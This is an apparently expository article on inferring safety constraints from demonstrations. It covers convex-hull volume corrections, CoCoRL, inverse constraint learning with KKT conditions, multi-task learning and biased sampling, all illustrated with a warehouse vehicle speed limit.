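If behavior is spread evenly over a convex region C, the likelihood has the same form as for a speed limit, with area in place of length:

|C|⁻ⁿ if C contains every demonstration, and 0 otherwise

The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains every demonstration, so it is the maximum likelihood estimate. Like a speed limit set at the highest observed speed, it causes false blocks but no false permits if the true region is convex.

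Baldin and Reiß (2016), in *Unbiased estimation of the volume of a convex body*, correct the area by multiplying it by

(N + 1)/(N₀ + 1)

where N is the number of demonstrations and N₀ is the number that lie in the interior of the hull rather than on its edge. The same formula corrects a volume in three or more dimensions. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Suppose we knew the density of the recordings, λ, meaning the average number per unit of area. The number of recordings on the edge of the hull is, on average, λ times the area that the hull misses. Dividing the number on the edge by λ therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the missing area.
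2. We don't know λ, but the interior recordings are spread evenly over the hull, so their number divided by the hull's area estimates it. Baldin and Reiß leave out the recordings on the edge, because those determined where the hull would be.
3. Dividing by N₀ + 1 instead of N₀ removes almost all the bias that comes from dividing by a random count.

Baldin and Reiß prove this for a model in which the number of recordings is random. If the hull contains λ₀ interior recordings on average, the mean of 1/(N₀ + 1) is (1 − e^(−λ₀))/λ₀, whereas an exactly unbiased correction needs 1/λ₀. The mean is 0.7% below 1/λ₀ when λ₀ is 5, and the difference is negligible when λ₀ is 50.

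In one dimension, the formula gives the same results as before. Of ten speeds from 5.3 to 8.0 km/h, two are on the edge and eight are in the interior, so the factor is 11/9. The width of the range grows from 2.7 to 3.3 km/h, and adding half the increase at each end gives an upper limit of 8.3 km/h. If the range is known to start at zero, only the fastest run is on the edge, and the factor becomes 11/10, which is the German tank correction.

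To turn the corrected volume into a boundary, Baldin and Reiß enlarge the hull about its center of gravity. In d dimensions, they multiply every distance from the center by the d-th root of the correction factor, which multiplies the hull's volume by that factor.

In the rectangle example from Chatterjee and colleagues, 15 of the 100 points were vertices, so the factor is 101/86. This raises the hull's area from 7.27, which is 9% below the true area of 8, to 8.53, which is 7% above it. They use a different factor, n/(n − V), where V is the number of vertices, and get 8.55. They also give a confidence interval that holds for any convex region, but at the 95% level the interval has no upper limit for these 100 points.

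### A correct area can still have unsafe edges

Even if the corrected area were exactly 8, the enlarged hull would almost certainly cross the true boundary. Since the hull and the true region would have the same area, the hull would allow an area of forbidden behavior equal to the area of permitted behavior it still missed.

In a rectangle, random points tend to come close to the sides but leave the corners empty. For example, a hull with an area of 7.27 might touch all four sides of a rectangle with an area of 8 and cut off the corners equally. Enlarging the hull to an area of 8 moves every edge about 5% farther from the center, so it crosses all four sides but still doesn't reach the corners. If one side were the vehicle's speed limit, the new boundary would allow speeds above it, yet the total area would look right because the area missing from the corners offsets the area added beyond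 the sides.

Baldin and Reiß simulated 500 samples from a polygon and found that enlarging the hull significantly reduced the combined area of false permits and false blocks, especially in small samples. The plain hull had no false permits, so the enlarged hull reduced the total by adding some false permits while removing a larger area of false blocks. Brunel notes that how well the enlarged hull performs in general is still an open question.

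The correction also assumes that runs are spread evenly across the permissible region. If drivers avoid its edges, the number of vertices still indicates what share of their runs will fall outside the hull, but not how much area the hull is missing. The corrected region would then usually be too small, for the same reason that 8.8 km/h would be too low a limit for drivers with a tail exponent of 3.

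### Other shapes

Baldin (2017) shows in *The wrapping hull and a unified framework for volume estimation* that the same factor also works for non-convex shapes, provided they come from a class in which the overlap of any two members also belongs to the class. The learner finds the smallest shape in the class that contains every demonstration, which Baldin calls the wrapping hull, and scales up its volume.

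One of these classes allows holes and dents, provided that a disk of a chosen size can sweep out all the forbidden space. In Baldin's example, the true region is a ring with a small separate disk in the middle, and its area is 0.620. The wrapping hull had an area of only 0.307, but the correction raised this to 0.578. An ordinary convex hull would have filled in the gap between the ring and the disk, a forbidden area of 0.165. An engineer looking only at the outer boundary might not notice such a large false permit in the middle of the data.

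The learner has to know how large a disk to use. If the disk is too big to fit into a real gap, the learner treats the gap as permitted. Baldin's simulations confirm that overestimating the size can harm the estimate. If the disk is too small, the wrapping hull breaks up around individual recordings. Baldin suggests a way to choose the size from the data, but tested it only in simulations.

### More dimensions need far more data

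In the worst case, the average share of a convex region that the hull misses shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2/(d + 1))

for n demonstrations in d dimensions. Brunel explains that no other method can improve on this rate for convex regions in general. The worst regions are ellipsoids, which are stretched or squashed balls. The table shows what the rate implies once the sample is large enough for it to apply.

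| Dimensions | Increase in data needed to halve the missing share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times |
| 2 | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 8 times |
| 10 | 45 times |
| 20 | about 1,450 times |

The missing share also starts out much larger in high dimensions. Sidorov (2018), in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer*, uses the fact that the hull of n points in a d-dimensional ball fills at most n/2ᵈ of the ball. For 228 demonstrations in 20 dimensions, that limit is about 0.02%. Sidorov's result also implies a more than 95% chance that all 228 are vertices of the hull.

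The volume correction is then useless because all 228 points are vertices. Chatterjee and colleagues' factor is undefined, since it divides by the number of points that aren't vertices. Baldin and Reiß's factor is 229, but even 229 times the hull's volume is at most 5% of the ball's. Enlarging the hull by that factor moves every vertex 31% farther from the center. Most of a 20-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface, so if the hull's center is near the ball's, about 227 of the 228 vertices end up outside the ball. The enlarged boundary would still forbid at least 95% of the permissible region, and nearly all its corners would be false permits. Chatterjee and colleagues' error bound suggests checking that the number of points that aren't vertices is much larger than √(nd). That number is 85 for the rectangle, where √(nd) is 14, and 0 for the ball, where √(nd) is 68.

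The same problem arises with other convex regions and uneven spreads. *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) proves that, for a broad family of distributions on convex regions, the number of demonstrations needed for the hull to have a significant volume grows at least exponentially with the dimension. *Random volumes in d-dimensional polytopes* (2020) notes that an exponential number is also enough for a cube. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018) reports that capturing nearly the whole volume of a ball takes more than an exponential number.

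A stronger assumption about shape can mostly avoid this problem. Suppose each of 20 measurements in the warehouse had its own lower and upper limit, independent of the others, and behavior was spread evenly between those limits. After 1,000 runs, a box from the lowest to the highest recorded value of each measurement would miss only 3.9% of the permissible region on average. But if the limits interact, the box will allow forbidden combinations. For example, it would allow the highest recorded speed with the heaviest recorded load, even if no driver had ever combined them.

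### CoCoRL

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the convex hull as the boundary without enlarging it. Its method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), learns which policies are safe rather than which individual states and actions are.

CoCoRL describes each policy by a list of features, such as the vehicle's speed, its position and whether it has crashed. It adds up each feature over a run, discounting later steps, and averages the totals over many runs. These averages represent each demonstrated policy as a single point, and CoCoRL uses the convex hull of the points as the safe set. A standard constrained learning algorithm searches for the policy inside the hull that does best on the new task.

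For CoCoRL, convexity follows from a more basic assumption, that every cost is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose one demonstrated policy has an average cost of J₁ and another has J₂, and both are at or below the threshold ξ. A policy whose feature averages lie a fraction w of the way from the second to the first has a cost of

wJ₁ + (1 − w)J₂ ≤ ξ

The same argument works for any number of demonstrations and constraints, so every policy in the hull is safe. The proof doesn't require knowing the demonstrators' rewards, and the demonstrators don't have to be good at the task as long as they are safe. In practice, the feature averages are estimated from a limited number of runs, so the guarantee is only that, with high probability, any violation will be small.

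The guarantee depends heavily on the features. If the only feature were average speed, a controller could match the average of a driver who never exceeded 8 km/h by alternating between standing still and driving at 16 km/h. A weighted sum of the features can express a speed limit only if at least one of them records how often the vehicle exceeds a particular speed. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitations of their method include the need for suitable features and the assumption that all demonstrations are safe.

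They also prove that the hull is the largest set guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside it, some set of constraints consistent with every demonstration would forbid that policy. Without further information, such as the demonstrators' rewards, any enlargement of the hull could therefore include an unsafe policy.

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goals and limits on how often the agent could enter 10 of the cells. Over 100 random seeds, it consistently returned safe policies, and its performance approached that of the best safe policy as it received more demonstrations. The same was true when the goals changed and when the grid's dynamics changed, with 20% of moves random during learning and none during testing. Several methods that inferred rewards instead of constraints broke the limits. An idealized imitator, which chose the best demonstrated policy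 for each task, was unsafe only when the dynamics changed.

The second test used a simulated four-way intersection and five random seeds. CoCoRL needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. It remained safe when it learned from left and right turns but had to go straight, and when the other drivers changed from very defensive to very aggressive. But some of this safety came from a fallback. When the hull was small, the optimizer sometimes found no policy inside it, so the vehicle stopped before the intersection and earned no reward. Every policy the optimizer did find inside the hull was safe.

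Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL forces the learner to replay what the experts did, so it can't generalize meaningfully and might do extremely badly on a new task. The objection is strongest when the features are very detailed. With a separate feature for every combination of state and action, the hull contains only mixtures of demonstrated behavior. If the new reward is also a weighted sum of the features, the best policy in the hull can't score higher than the best demonstration. With coarser features, a new policy can have feature averages inside the hull without copying any expert, as the vehicle that learned to go straight did. Kim and colleagues instead search a class of plausible constraints, which allows more new behavior but makes reliability depend on how well that class is chosen.

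Papadopoulos and Vouros go further, with a method that deliberately trades off caution against promising, high-reward behavior that may include unsafe steps. It therefore lacks the kind of guarantee CoCoRL offers.

CoCoRL also needs more demonstrations as the number of dimensions grows, although they don't have to be spread evenly. If a demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of the features, one of the corners of the true safe set is optimal, and recording every corner would make the hull match that set exactly. Lindner and colleagues derive how many demonstrations are enough for a 95% chance that the hull contains an optimal policy for a new task of the same kind. That number is about 4,100 if the safe set has 32 corners, like a five-dimensional box, and about 203,000 if it has 1,024 corners, like a ten-dimensional box. These are worst-case figures, and the intersection needed far fewer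 demonstrations.

### How much does order help?

Some sets of behavior, such as the files an AI agent may open, have no meaningful distances between their members, so there is no straight line between two examples. Chatterjee and colleagues show that the amount of data needed to estimate the size of such a set depends on whether its members have an order.

If the permitted items have no order, the only clue to how many there are is how often the same item appears twice. Suppose an agent opens files at random from a permitted set. If the first repeat comes at the T-th file, a natural estimate of the number of permitted files is T(T − 1)/2. With a million permitted files, the first repeat would come after about 1,250 on average. The sample needed to estimate a set's size is roughly the square root of that size. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't show which unseen files are permitted. A margin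 doesn't apply to an unordered set, because no item comes next after the observed ones.

If the set is fully ordered, like speeds or serial numbers, every value below the highest one observed is permitted, and the German tank correction estimates how far above it the limit lies. With n demonstrations spread evenly over the set, the relative error is about 1/n regardless of the set's size, so a few dozen demonstrations are enough for a thousand values or a billion.

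Many safety limits have a partial order, which means that some pairs of behaviors can be compared and others can't. If it is safe to drive at 6 km/h with a load of 300 kg, it should also be safe to drive more slowly with a lighter load. But we can't infer from this whether it is safe to drive at 4 km/h with 500 kg.

Suppose the vehicle has ten speed settings and ten weight classes, giving 100 combinations. Among ten different recorded runs, four are outermost: speed 8 with weight 2, speed 7 with weight 4, speed 5 with weight 6, and speed 3 with weight 8. Each of the other six is no faster and no heavier than one of these four. The recordings alone permit only ten combinations. Using the order to also permit every combination that is no faster and no heavier than a recorded run raises the total to 46. None of the added combinations is unsafe as long as reducing speed or weight never makes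 a safe combination unsafe.

Chatterjee and colleagues estimate the full size by multiplying the 46 by the number of runs and dividing by the number of runs that another run covers, which gives 46 × 10/6, or about 77 permitted combinations. The estimate is reliable only if the number of covered runs is much larger than √n, and here the two values are 6 and 3.2. It also doesn't identify the other 31 combinations, so an engineer who wanted to add them would still have to choose a direction, such as more speed or more weight.

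| Structure | Example | What one demonstration permits | Data needed to estimate the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order | files | only itself | about the square root of the set's size |
| Partial order | speed and weight | anything no faster and no heavier | enough for covered runs to far outnumber √n |
| Full order | speed | anything no faster | a few dozen, whatever the size |

A partial order becomes less useful as the number of measurements grows. If the measurements are independent, the chance that one random run is at or below another on all d of them is 1/2ᵈ, which is one in four for two measurements and about one in a million for 20. Among 1,000 runs with 20 measurements, fewer than one on average would be at or below another on all of them. The order would then permit almost no behavior between the recordings and the limits except what the recordings had already come close to.

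## What do the demonstrators' goals reveal about where the limit lies?

The drivers' speeds alone can't show whether a limit or a preference kept them at or below 8.0 km/h. But if a faster trip would have served their goals better and none of them took one, it was probably forbidden.

Suppose an hour of driving costs the warehouse $20, and wear and energy add 1 cent per kilometer times the square of the speed in km/h. A trip at a steady speed v then costs, in dollars per kilometer,

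C(v) = 20/v + 0.01v²

The cheapest speed is 10 km/h, at $3.00 per kilometer. The fastest recorded run, at 8.0 km/h, cost $3.14 per kilometer. Any speed between 8.0 and 12.3 km/h would have been cheaper, so if that driver minimized cost and could choose any speed up to the limit, the limit is exactly 8.0 km/h.

The right margin is then zero, because a driver with a reason to go faster drives right up to the limit instead of stopping at a random point below it. The correction for evenly spread speeds, which put the limit at 8.8 km/h, would be a mistake here.

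All of this depends on the cost formula. If wear and energy really cost 1.95 cents instead of 1 cent, 8.0 km/h is the cheapest speed, and the driver would have chosen it with or without a limit. An engineer who assumed 1 cent would mistake that preference for a limit. If the true figure is 1 cent and the engineer assumes 1.95, the run at 8.0 km/h looks like a free choice, so the engineer would miss a real limit and find no reason to avoid 9 km/h.

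### Cheaper trips that nobody took

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm for whole trips. In their work, "cost" means whatever the demonstrator wants to keep low, such as time or distance. It is the opposite of a reward and has nothing to do with the safety costs in earlier sections. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Take a demonstration and assume that it is the cheapest safe way to do the task.
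2. Generate many other trips that have the same start and goal, that the vehicle could physically make, and that cost less.
3. Treat each cheaper trip as breaking the unknown constraint at some point.
4. Divide the possible states into cells, and label each cell 1 (forbidden) or 0 (permitted) so that the labels along every demonstration add up to 0 and the labels along every cheaper trip add up to at least 1.

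For the second step, Chou and colleagues use hit-and-run sampling. It starts from one trip that meets the demonstrator's goal better than the demonstrated trip, changes it in a random direction by a random amount that keeps it better, and repeats. The fourth step is an integer program, a search over whole-number choices that standard software can solve.

A trip that would have served the driver's goal better than the demonstrated one must break a limit somewhere along the way. Suppose a driver who wants to save time goes around a loading bay at 8 km/h. Cutting across the bay at 9 km/h would be faster, so either the bay or the speed must be off limits, but the comparison doesn't show which. Chou and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by changing only a short piece of the demonstration at a time. If the new trip follows the driver's route and differs only in going 9 km/h on one stretch, the speed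 on that stretch must be off limits.

One experiment measured how much the shorter trips help rule out forbidden regions. It used a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, where the demonstrator took the shortest safe path. With 25 cells, about 34 million forbidden regions are possible before the first demonstration. The table gives the number still possible after each demonstration.

| Demonstrations | Regions consistent with the demonstrations | Regions also consistent with the cheaper trips |
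|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

More demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish between the last three. These differ in two cells, and no task has a shorter path that crosses only one of those cells.

Trips that would have served the demonstrators' goals better also reveal only the edge of a forbidden region. Chou and colleagues prove that if the system can move at most a certain distance in one time step, the method can prove a state is forbidden only if it lies within that distance of the region's edge. Suppose the vehicle can gain 0.5 km/h per step and the limit is 8 km/h. The method may be able to show that 8.3 km/h is forbidden, but it can't show this for 12 km/h. Any trip that reaches 12 km/h first passes through lower forbidden speeds, which could already explain why nobody took it. To rule out 12 km/h, an engineer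 has to assume that anything faster than a forbidden speed is also forbidden.

In one experiment by Chou and colleagues, the unknown constraint was a single number, as it is in the warehouse. A simulated robot had to cross hilly ground without entering any slope steeper than 0.05, and their algorithm recovered this limit exactly from one demonstration. The task suited the method well because a planning algorithm produced the demonstration, the cost function was known, and 0.05 was one of the values on the grid they used.

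### When the drivers aren't perfect

People rarely find the safe trip with the lowest cost, so Chou and colleagues assume that a demonstration's cost exceeds that minimum by at most a fraction δ. A trip is then certain to be forbidden only if its cost is less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. With the warehouse's cost formula, this conclusion weakens quickly as δ grows.

| Allowance for imperfect driving (δ) | Limit implied by the run at 8.0 km/h |
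|---|---|
| 0% | exactly 8.0 km/h |
| 2% | between 8.0 and 8.5 km/h |
| 4% | between 8.0 and 9.2 km/h |
| 5% or more | at least 8.0 km/h, with no upper bound |

The upper bound on the limit disappears because the cost hardly changes near its minimum. Driving at 8.0 instead of 10 km/h raises the cost by only 4.7%, so a driver who is within 5% of perfect could have chosen 8.0 km/h by accident. If time were the only cost, every increase in speed would clearly reduce it, and an allowance of 10% would still put the limit between 8.0 and 8.8 km/h.

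The other nine runs help check how large the allowance should be. If the slowest driver held a steady 5.3 km/h, that run cost $4.05 per kilometer, 29% more than the run at 8.0 km/h. Either the drivers are at least 29% away from perfect, in which case the fastest run gives no upper bound, or the slow drivers had other goals, such as protecting a fragile load. An engineer who attributes the slow runs to other goals should have evidence, because the same explanation would also fit the fast runs.

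Chou and colleagues also tried their method on people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated any trip with a cost below 90% of the demonstration's as certainly forbidden. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that a trip was forbidden fell steadily from 1 to 0. The resulting map had the largest error of all their experiments. They had expected this because some of the labels were probably wrong.

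### Safe, unsafe and undetermined

A grid becomes impractical when behavior has many dimensions, and it can mark a cell as safe only if a demonstration passed through it. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) replaces the cells with a family of shapes, such as boxes whose sides can be placed anywhere. The simplest case is a speed limit, which has one unknown number.

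Several members of the family usually fit the evidence, so the method sorts behavior into three groups. Behavior is guaranteed safe if every constraint that fits permits it, guaranteed unsafe if every one forbids it, and undetermined otherwise. To classify a speed of 9 km/h, for example, the software adds the requirement that 9 km/h is forbidden and searches for a limit that fits. If there is none, 9 km/h is guaranteed safe. The software then repeats the search with the requirement that 9 km/h is permitted, and if no limit fits, 9 km/h is guaranteed unsafe.

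With a 4% allowance for imperfect driving, speeds up to 8.0 km/h are guaranteed safe, speeds above about 9.2 km/h are guaranteed unsafe, and speeds in between are undetermined. A margin of more than about 1.2 km/h above 8.0 km/h would contradict the evidence. The choice among smaller margins depends on how harmful it would be to allow an unsafe speed or forbid a safe one. Without the cost formula, the ten speeds would leave everything above 8.0 km/h undetermined.

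Chou and colleagues prove that both guaranteed sets are correct for discrete time steps if the family of shapes includes the true constraint and the more efficient trips really are forbidden. The guarantee still holds if the family is more complicated than necessary, although the sets may be small. It fails if the family is too simple. In one test, the forbidden region was a U made of three boxes, and the algorithm added boxes only when the evidence required them. After the second demonstration, it was still using two boxes and wrongly marked some permitted space as unsafe. The error disappeared once it added the third box.

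Nobody can tell from the data alone that a family is complicated enough, because there may be a forbidden region that no demonstrator had a reason to approach. For instance, a warehouse might have a lower limit for wet floors than for dry ones, and ten runs on dry floors would never reveal it.

When the family is right, a few demonstrations can be enough. The method exactly recovered a simulated quadrotor drone's limits on rotation speed about all three axes from two demonstrations, which the researchers had chosen to be informative. In another test, the method still learned the constraint from randomly chosen demonstrations but needed more of them.

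Human demonstrations gave slightly worse results. A person in virtual reality guided a simulated robot arm five times, keeping its hand within hidden limits on position and angle. After the first few demonstrations, the method ruled out too much of one angle's range. The fifth demonstration included extreme values of that angle, which removed most of the error. Chou and colleagues attribute the error to dividing continuous motion into discrete steps and to not knowing exactly how far from optimal the person's demonstrations were.

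### Binding limits and slack limits

Generating cheaper trips is hard for machines with complicated motion. A different approach uses the slope of the cost at the demonstration itself. It relies on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which the best solution to a problem with limits normally has to satisfy. For a driver who minimizes C(v) while keeping v at or below L, they are

C′(v) + λ = 0, λ ≥ 0, v ≤ L, λ(v − L) = 0

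C′(v) is how fast the cost changes as speed rises. The multiplier λ measures how strongly the limit constrains the driver. The last condition requires that either λ be zero or v equal L.

At 8.0 km/h, the slope of the warehouse's cost is −0.1525, so λ is 0.1525. Raising the limit slightly would save the driver about 15 cents per kilometer for each extra km/h. Because λ is positive, the limit is binding, so v must equal L and the limit is exactly 8.0 km/h.

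If the slope at 8.0 km/h were zero, λ would be zero too. The driver would be content at that speed, and the limit could be 8.0, 12 or 50 km/h. When the limit is slack like this, demonstrations give only a lower bound on it, however many contented drivers the warehouse records.

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, search for constraints under which each demonstration need only be better than small variations of itself. A driver who took a roundabout route but chose the best speed along it can still provide good evidence about the speed limit, whereas the 2018 method would treat every better route as forbidden.

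The 2020 method also allows for doubt about the demonstrator's goal by treating parts of the cost formula as unknown. It counts behavior as guaranteed safe or unsafe only if that conclusion holds for every version of the formula that fits. Suppose the warehouse knows only that the figure for wear and energy is between 0.5 and 1.5 cents. The multiplier at 8.0 km/h is positive throughout that range, so the limit is still exactly 8.0 km/h. If the range is instead 0.5 to 2 cents, it includes 1.95 cents, the figure at which 8.0 km/h is the cheapest speed, and the method can no longer determine whether speeds above 8.0 km/h are safe. The engineer therefore needs to know whether the figure is above or below 1.95 cents, but not its exact value.

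Varying the costs in the formula only protects against uncertainty about the costs someone thought to include. If the drivers stay 2 km/h below a limit of 10 km/h because they fear being fired for speeding, and the formula has no term for that fear, the KKT conditions will put the limit at 8.0 km/h with no sign of uncertainty, and varying the cost of wear won't reveal the mistake.

### Counterfactual KKT

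Counterfactual KKT, a method by Zhang and colleagues, whose single-number estimates and maze maps appeared earlier, combines the slope of the reward with the search for better trips. It is for machines whose motion nobody can write as formulas and for constraints whose shape is unknown.

The method trains a neural network on the expert's runs to predict how the machine moves. It then takes stretches of 24 steps from those runs, makes 64 random variations of the expert's actions for each stretch, and uses the network to predict the results, so no one has to carry out the risky variations. It keeps the variations that would have earned more reward than the expert's own actions, including an estimate of the reward still to come after the 24 steps. The estimate matters because a vehicle can briefly gain time by accelerating toward a dead end.

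Zhang and colleagues prove that every variation kept in this way must break the constraint, provided the expert's run is the best possible safe one and the predictions are perfect. Neither condition holds in practice, so they checked the kept variations against the real limits on five simulated robots and found that between 92% and 100% contained a violation.

A second neural network then learns the boundary. It is trained to classify the kept variations as forbidden and the expert's runs as permitted, and to favor boundaries that nearly satisfy the KKT conditions. The next table compares the share of test behavior that the learned boundaries permitted with the share the true limits permitted. The test behavior came from less careful runs that were not used in training the network.

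| Robot and hidden limit | Truly permitted | Permitted using KKT alone | Permitted using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four legs, forward speed | 77% | 99% | 68% |
| Four legs, joint speed | 63% | 89% | 53% |
| One leg, foot angle | 45% | 59% | 24% |
| Running robot, position | 51% | 39% | 36% |
| Two legs, forward speed | 26% | 69% | 20% |

The KKT conditions alone permitted too much on four of the five robots, because they use only the expert's own states and provide little information about the rest. The better-than-expert variations alone forbade everything in the test data. Combining the two came much closer to the truth, but still permitted too little in all five cases.

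Zhang and colleagues then trained robots to do the tasks within the learned boundaries. Over ten repetitions, these robots broke the true limits 35% to 97% less often than robots trained with the main earlier method. That method also learned from 200,000 steps of possibly unsafe behavior, whereas the new one learned its boundary from about 50,000 safe steps. Both methods then used the larger dataset to train the robots.

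Of the two robots with a forward speed limit, the four-legged one broke its limit in an average of 2.8 steps out of 1,000, and the two-legged one in 74. The two-legged robot's boundary permitted too little overall but still allowed violations. Its scores ranked a forbidden state above a permitted one only about 70% of the time, so part of the boundary was in the wrong place, and moving all of it inward or outward would not fix that.

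These results use the robots' true rewards. Zhang and colleagues also tried a learned reward, trained only to predict the true reward's values. Average violations rose on all five robots, from about 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps on the four-legged robot with the joint limit. A model can predict a reward's values accurately and still get its slope wrong, and the KKT conditions depend on the slope. Training the model to match the slopes as well reduced violations on every robot, to 67 per 1,000 steps on that four-legged robot. But the correct slopes came from the true reward, which nobody has for a human driver.

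### Several goals and one limit

Because drivers' preferences should change with the task and a safety limit should not, the warehouse can test whether its drivers are obeying a limit or just saving on wear. Suppose wear and energy do cost 1.95 cents, and urgent deliveries raise the value of an hour from $20 to $60. The cheapest speed then rises from 8.0 to 11.5 km/h. If drivers on urgent deliveries still never exceed 8.0 km/h, wear no longer explains their speed well, and a limit is much more likely.

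Kim and colleagues learn a single constraint from many tasks that share it. Their algorithm trains a policy for each task to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint. It then changes the constraint to penalize what these policies do and the experts don't, and repeats both steps. The resulting constraint forbids high-reward behavior that the experts on every task avoid.

They first tested the single-task version on a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit of 0.75. They allowed only constraints that were linear in speed, so the algorithm mainly had to find the cut-off. Its estimate converged to 0.75 over about 15 rounds, and the trained robot's reward and safety matched the expert's.

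Kim and colleagues then repeated the experiment with random noise in the expert's actions. The algorithm no longer recovered the limit exactly, even though it still had the true reward and the right kind of constraint. The learned boundary was still good enough for this task, because the robot earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

Their maze experiment shows how much varied goals can help. The robot could walk through the walls of a simulated maze, but each step inside a wall counted as a violation. Each of the ten tasks had a different goal along the maze's right-hand side. A network trained on one task learned walls that didn't exist, because the expert had no reason to visit those parts of the maze. These false walls would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training ten networks separately and combining their maps didn't help, since each map had false walls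 of its own. A single network trained on all ten tasks recovered the maze almost perfectly.

The experiment tested the map on the same ten tasks that supplied the demonstrations, so it doesn't show how the network would do with a goal in a part of the maze that no expert had visited. Kim and colleagues prove that learning from enough tasks leads to good average performance and safety on new tasks of the same kind. The number of tasks needed grows slowly with the number of candidate constraints, but halving the allowed error takes four times as many tasks.

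Recovering the constraint everywhere is much harder. For a task with 100 combinations of state and action, their condition for exact recovery requires 100 experts with different goals, all performing optimally and all limited by the constraint. They regard this as unrealistic and describe exact recovery, the aim of Chou and colleagues, as a red herring. Their objection is reasonable for a warehouse that only needs its usual deliveries done safely. It has less force if the warehouse plans to use the boundary for new jobs, because the limit then matters in places where the earlier drivers had no reason to go.

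### A limit that depends on the brakes

Even perfect drivers with known goals may reveal the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the hazard itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* proves in two steps that constraint inference finds these states.

Two different constraints lead to the same behavior. One forbids hitting a wall. The other also forbids every state from which the vehicle can no longer avoid hitting it. A driver who never hits the wall never enters those states either, so the best safe policy is the same under both constraints, and we can't tell from a recording which one a driver is following.

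The second step assumes a somewhat random expert who, given enough time, visits every safe state. An unconstrained learner visits every state, including the unsafe ones. A perfect classifier trained to distinguish the expert's states from the learner's will forbid exactly the states from which failure is unavoidable.

The paper tests the theory on a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle. One version could change speed and direction about twice as strongly as the other. The researchers collected about 200 demonstrations for each version, learned a constraint from each set, and separately calculated the states from which a crash was unavoidable. The learned constraints resembled the calculated regions, and the less maneuverable car's region was larger even though the obstacle was the same. This evidence comes from one simple system, and the paper attributes the remaining errors to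 areas the experts seldom visited.

For the warehouse, the result means that the 8.0 km/h limit may depend on the vehicle's brakes. Suppose drivers can see only 2.5 m ahead at a blind corner and must be able to stop within that distance. If the brakes slow the vehicle by 1 m/s every second, the highest safe speed is about 8 km/h. The drivers would benefit from going faster, the multiplier is positive, and the KKT conditions correctly put the limit at 8 km/h. Keeping that limit at the same corner would cause false blocks if the brakes were twice as strong, because the safe speed would be 11.4 km/h, and false permits if they were half as strong, because it would be 5.7 km/h.

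In the paper's own analysis, a constraint moved to another machine errs only by being too cautious. If the first machine was clumsier than the second, the second has to avoid states from which it could easily recover. If the first could always escape at the last moment, its constraint covers little more than the hazard itself and transfers well. A constraint moved from a moderately agile machine to a clumsy one can also forbid too much.

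That analysis assumes the second machine plans far enough ahead, given its own brakes, to stay out of the forbidden region. A simple controller that checks only whether its current state is permitted may brake too late. At 8 km/h, the vehicle with the weak brakes needs 4.9 m to stop, so it could be 3 m from a wall, outside the forbidden region learned from the original vehicle, and still be certain to hit the wall.

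The paper suggests, as future work, a way to recover the hazard itself. Researchers would collect demonstrations from machines with different dynamics, learn a constraint from each, and forbid only the states that all of the constraints forbid. This overlap would still include a wall and exclude most of the extra stopping distance. But if even one constraint omitted a real hazard, the overlap would omit it too, and every machine that used the result would be allowed to enter it.

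## What does biased sampling do to the error?

More runs can't correct an error that all the runs share. Suppose the vehicle's true limit is 10 km/h, but its drivers all learned from the same cautious instructor and never exceed 8 km/h. If their top speeds spread evenly up to 8 km/h, the highest of n runs falls short of the limit by an average of

(10 − 8) + 8/(n + 1)

The second term is a shortfall from having too few runs. It is 0.73 km/h for ten runs and less than 0.01 km/h for a thousand. The first term is a bias of 2 km/h, which stays the same however many runs the warehouse records.

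The correction for evenly spread speeds removes only the shortfall, so its estimate averages 8 km/h at every sample size and converges to that value as runs are added. The 95% upper confidence limit should be at or above the true limit in 95% of samples, but with biased sampling this is no longer guaranteed.

| Runs | Average maximum (km/h) | Average corrected estimate (km/h) | Average 95% upper limit (km/h) | Samples in which the upper limit reaches 10 km/h |
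|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 12.1 | 85% |
| 10 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 53% |
| 20 | 7.6 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 0% |
| 100 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 0% |

From 14 runs onward, the upper limit can't reach 10 km/h in any sample. Bayesian probabilities go wrong in the same way, and more data makes the warehouse more confident in a wrong answer. With the 1/L prior and a maximum of 8.0 km/h, the probability that the limit is above 10 km/h is 11% after 10 runs, 1.2% after 20 and about one in five billion after 100.

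### A limit and a habit can look the same

Suppose the drivers' speeds spread evenly up to either the true limit or their own habitual ceiling, whichever is lower. A limit of 8 km/h with no habit then gives every possible set of recordings the same likelihood as a limit of 10 km/h with a habit of never exceeding 8. An engineer who starts by thinking the two explanations equally probable should still think so after a million runs. Statisticians call this an identification problem because no amount of data of this kind can show which explanation is right.

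The highway part of the 2022 benchmark by Liu and colleagues shows how easily a learner could make this mistake. It uses recordings of cars on German highways that, they note, have no speed limit. A learner that took the highest recorded speed for a legal limit would be wrong. Liu and colleagues had to choose their own limit, and settled on 40 m/s (144 km/h) after rejecting 30 and 35 m/s because many of the recorded cars were going faster.

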